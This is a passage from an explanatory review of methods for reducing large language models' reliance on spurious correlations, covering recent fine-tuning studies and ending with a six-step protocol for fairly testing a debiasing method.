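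Studies of large language models need to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Studies of BERT did not need this comparison because BERT cannot do these tasks before fine-tuning. A large language model can, and it may be more robust before fine-tuning than any fine-tuned version. In their experiments, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the challenging datasets by 5.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Other ways of adding harder training examples did improve accuracy on these datasets, so the negative result applies specifically to misclassified examples.

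Larger models can still rely on spurious features. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training objectives for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task with a spurious ratio of 90%, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 31.4% after supervised fine-tuning, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%.

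Other recent methods debias language models without difficulty scores. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, split each prediction into two steps, first identifying the events in a question and then reasoning about them. With only 100 training examples, their models of about 3 billion parameters outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on two reasoning benchmarks. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds an unwanted feature, such as a political slant, in the weight changes from an ordinary fine-tuning run. It then trains again, blocking updates that would increase the model's reliance on that feature.

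The positive evidence for methods that use difficulty therefore comes only from smaller models. The largest model in the studies covered here is Korakakis and colleagues' T5-3B. None of these studies tested whether forgetting counts or early losses would help to debias a current large language model.

### A test protocol

A practitioner can check a debiasing method with the following steps:

1. **Fix the selection rule.** Before training, decide how to choose the settings and record which labels this requires. Give every method the same number of trials. If a method is supposed to work without group labels, choose its settings without them and use group labels only for the final test.
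2. **Run the controls.** Include standard training, equal sampling of classes, and the same debiasing procedure with randomly selected examples. Add last-layer retraining if held-out data are available, and the original model if it can already do the task. With group labels, also train on groups of equal size.
3. **Repeat the whole procedure.** Use at least five seeds and repeat the scoring as well as the final training. Add runs if the expected gain is less than two standard errors.
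4. **Report every group.** Give the accuracy and number of test examples for each group, along with in-distribution accuracy and the scores of individual runs.
5. **Test a second, unrelated shift.** Choose a spurious feature that the method did not target, and do not use this test to select settings.
6. **Define failure in advance.** The method has failed if it does not beat the best control with access to the same labels by more than the variation between runs. It has also failed if it makes the model clearly worse on the second shift, or if in-distribution accuracy falls by more than the user decided beforehand to accept.
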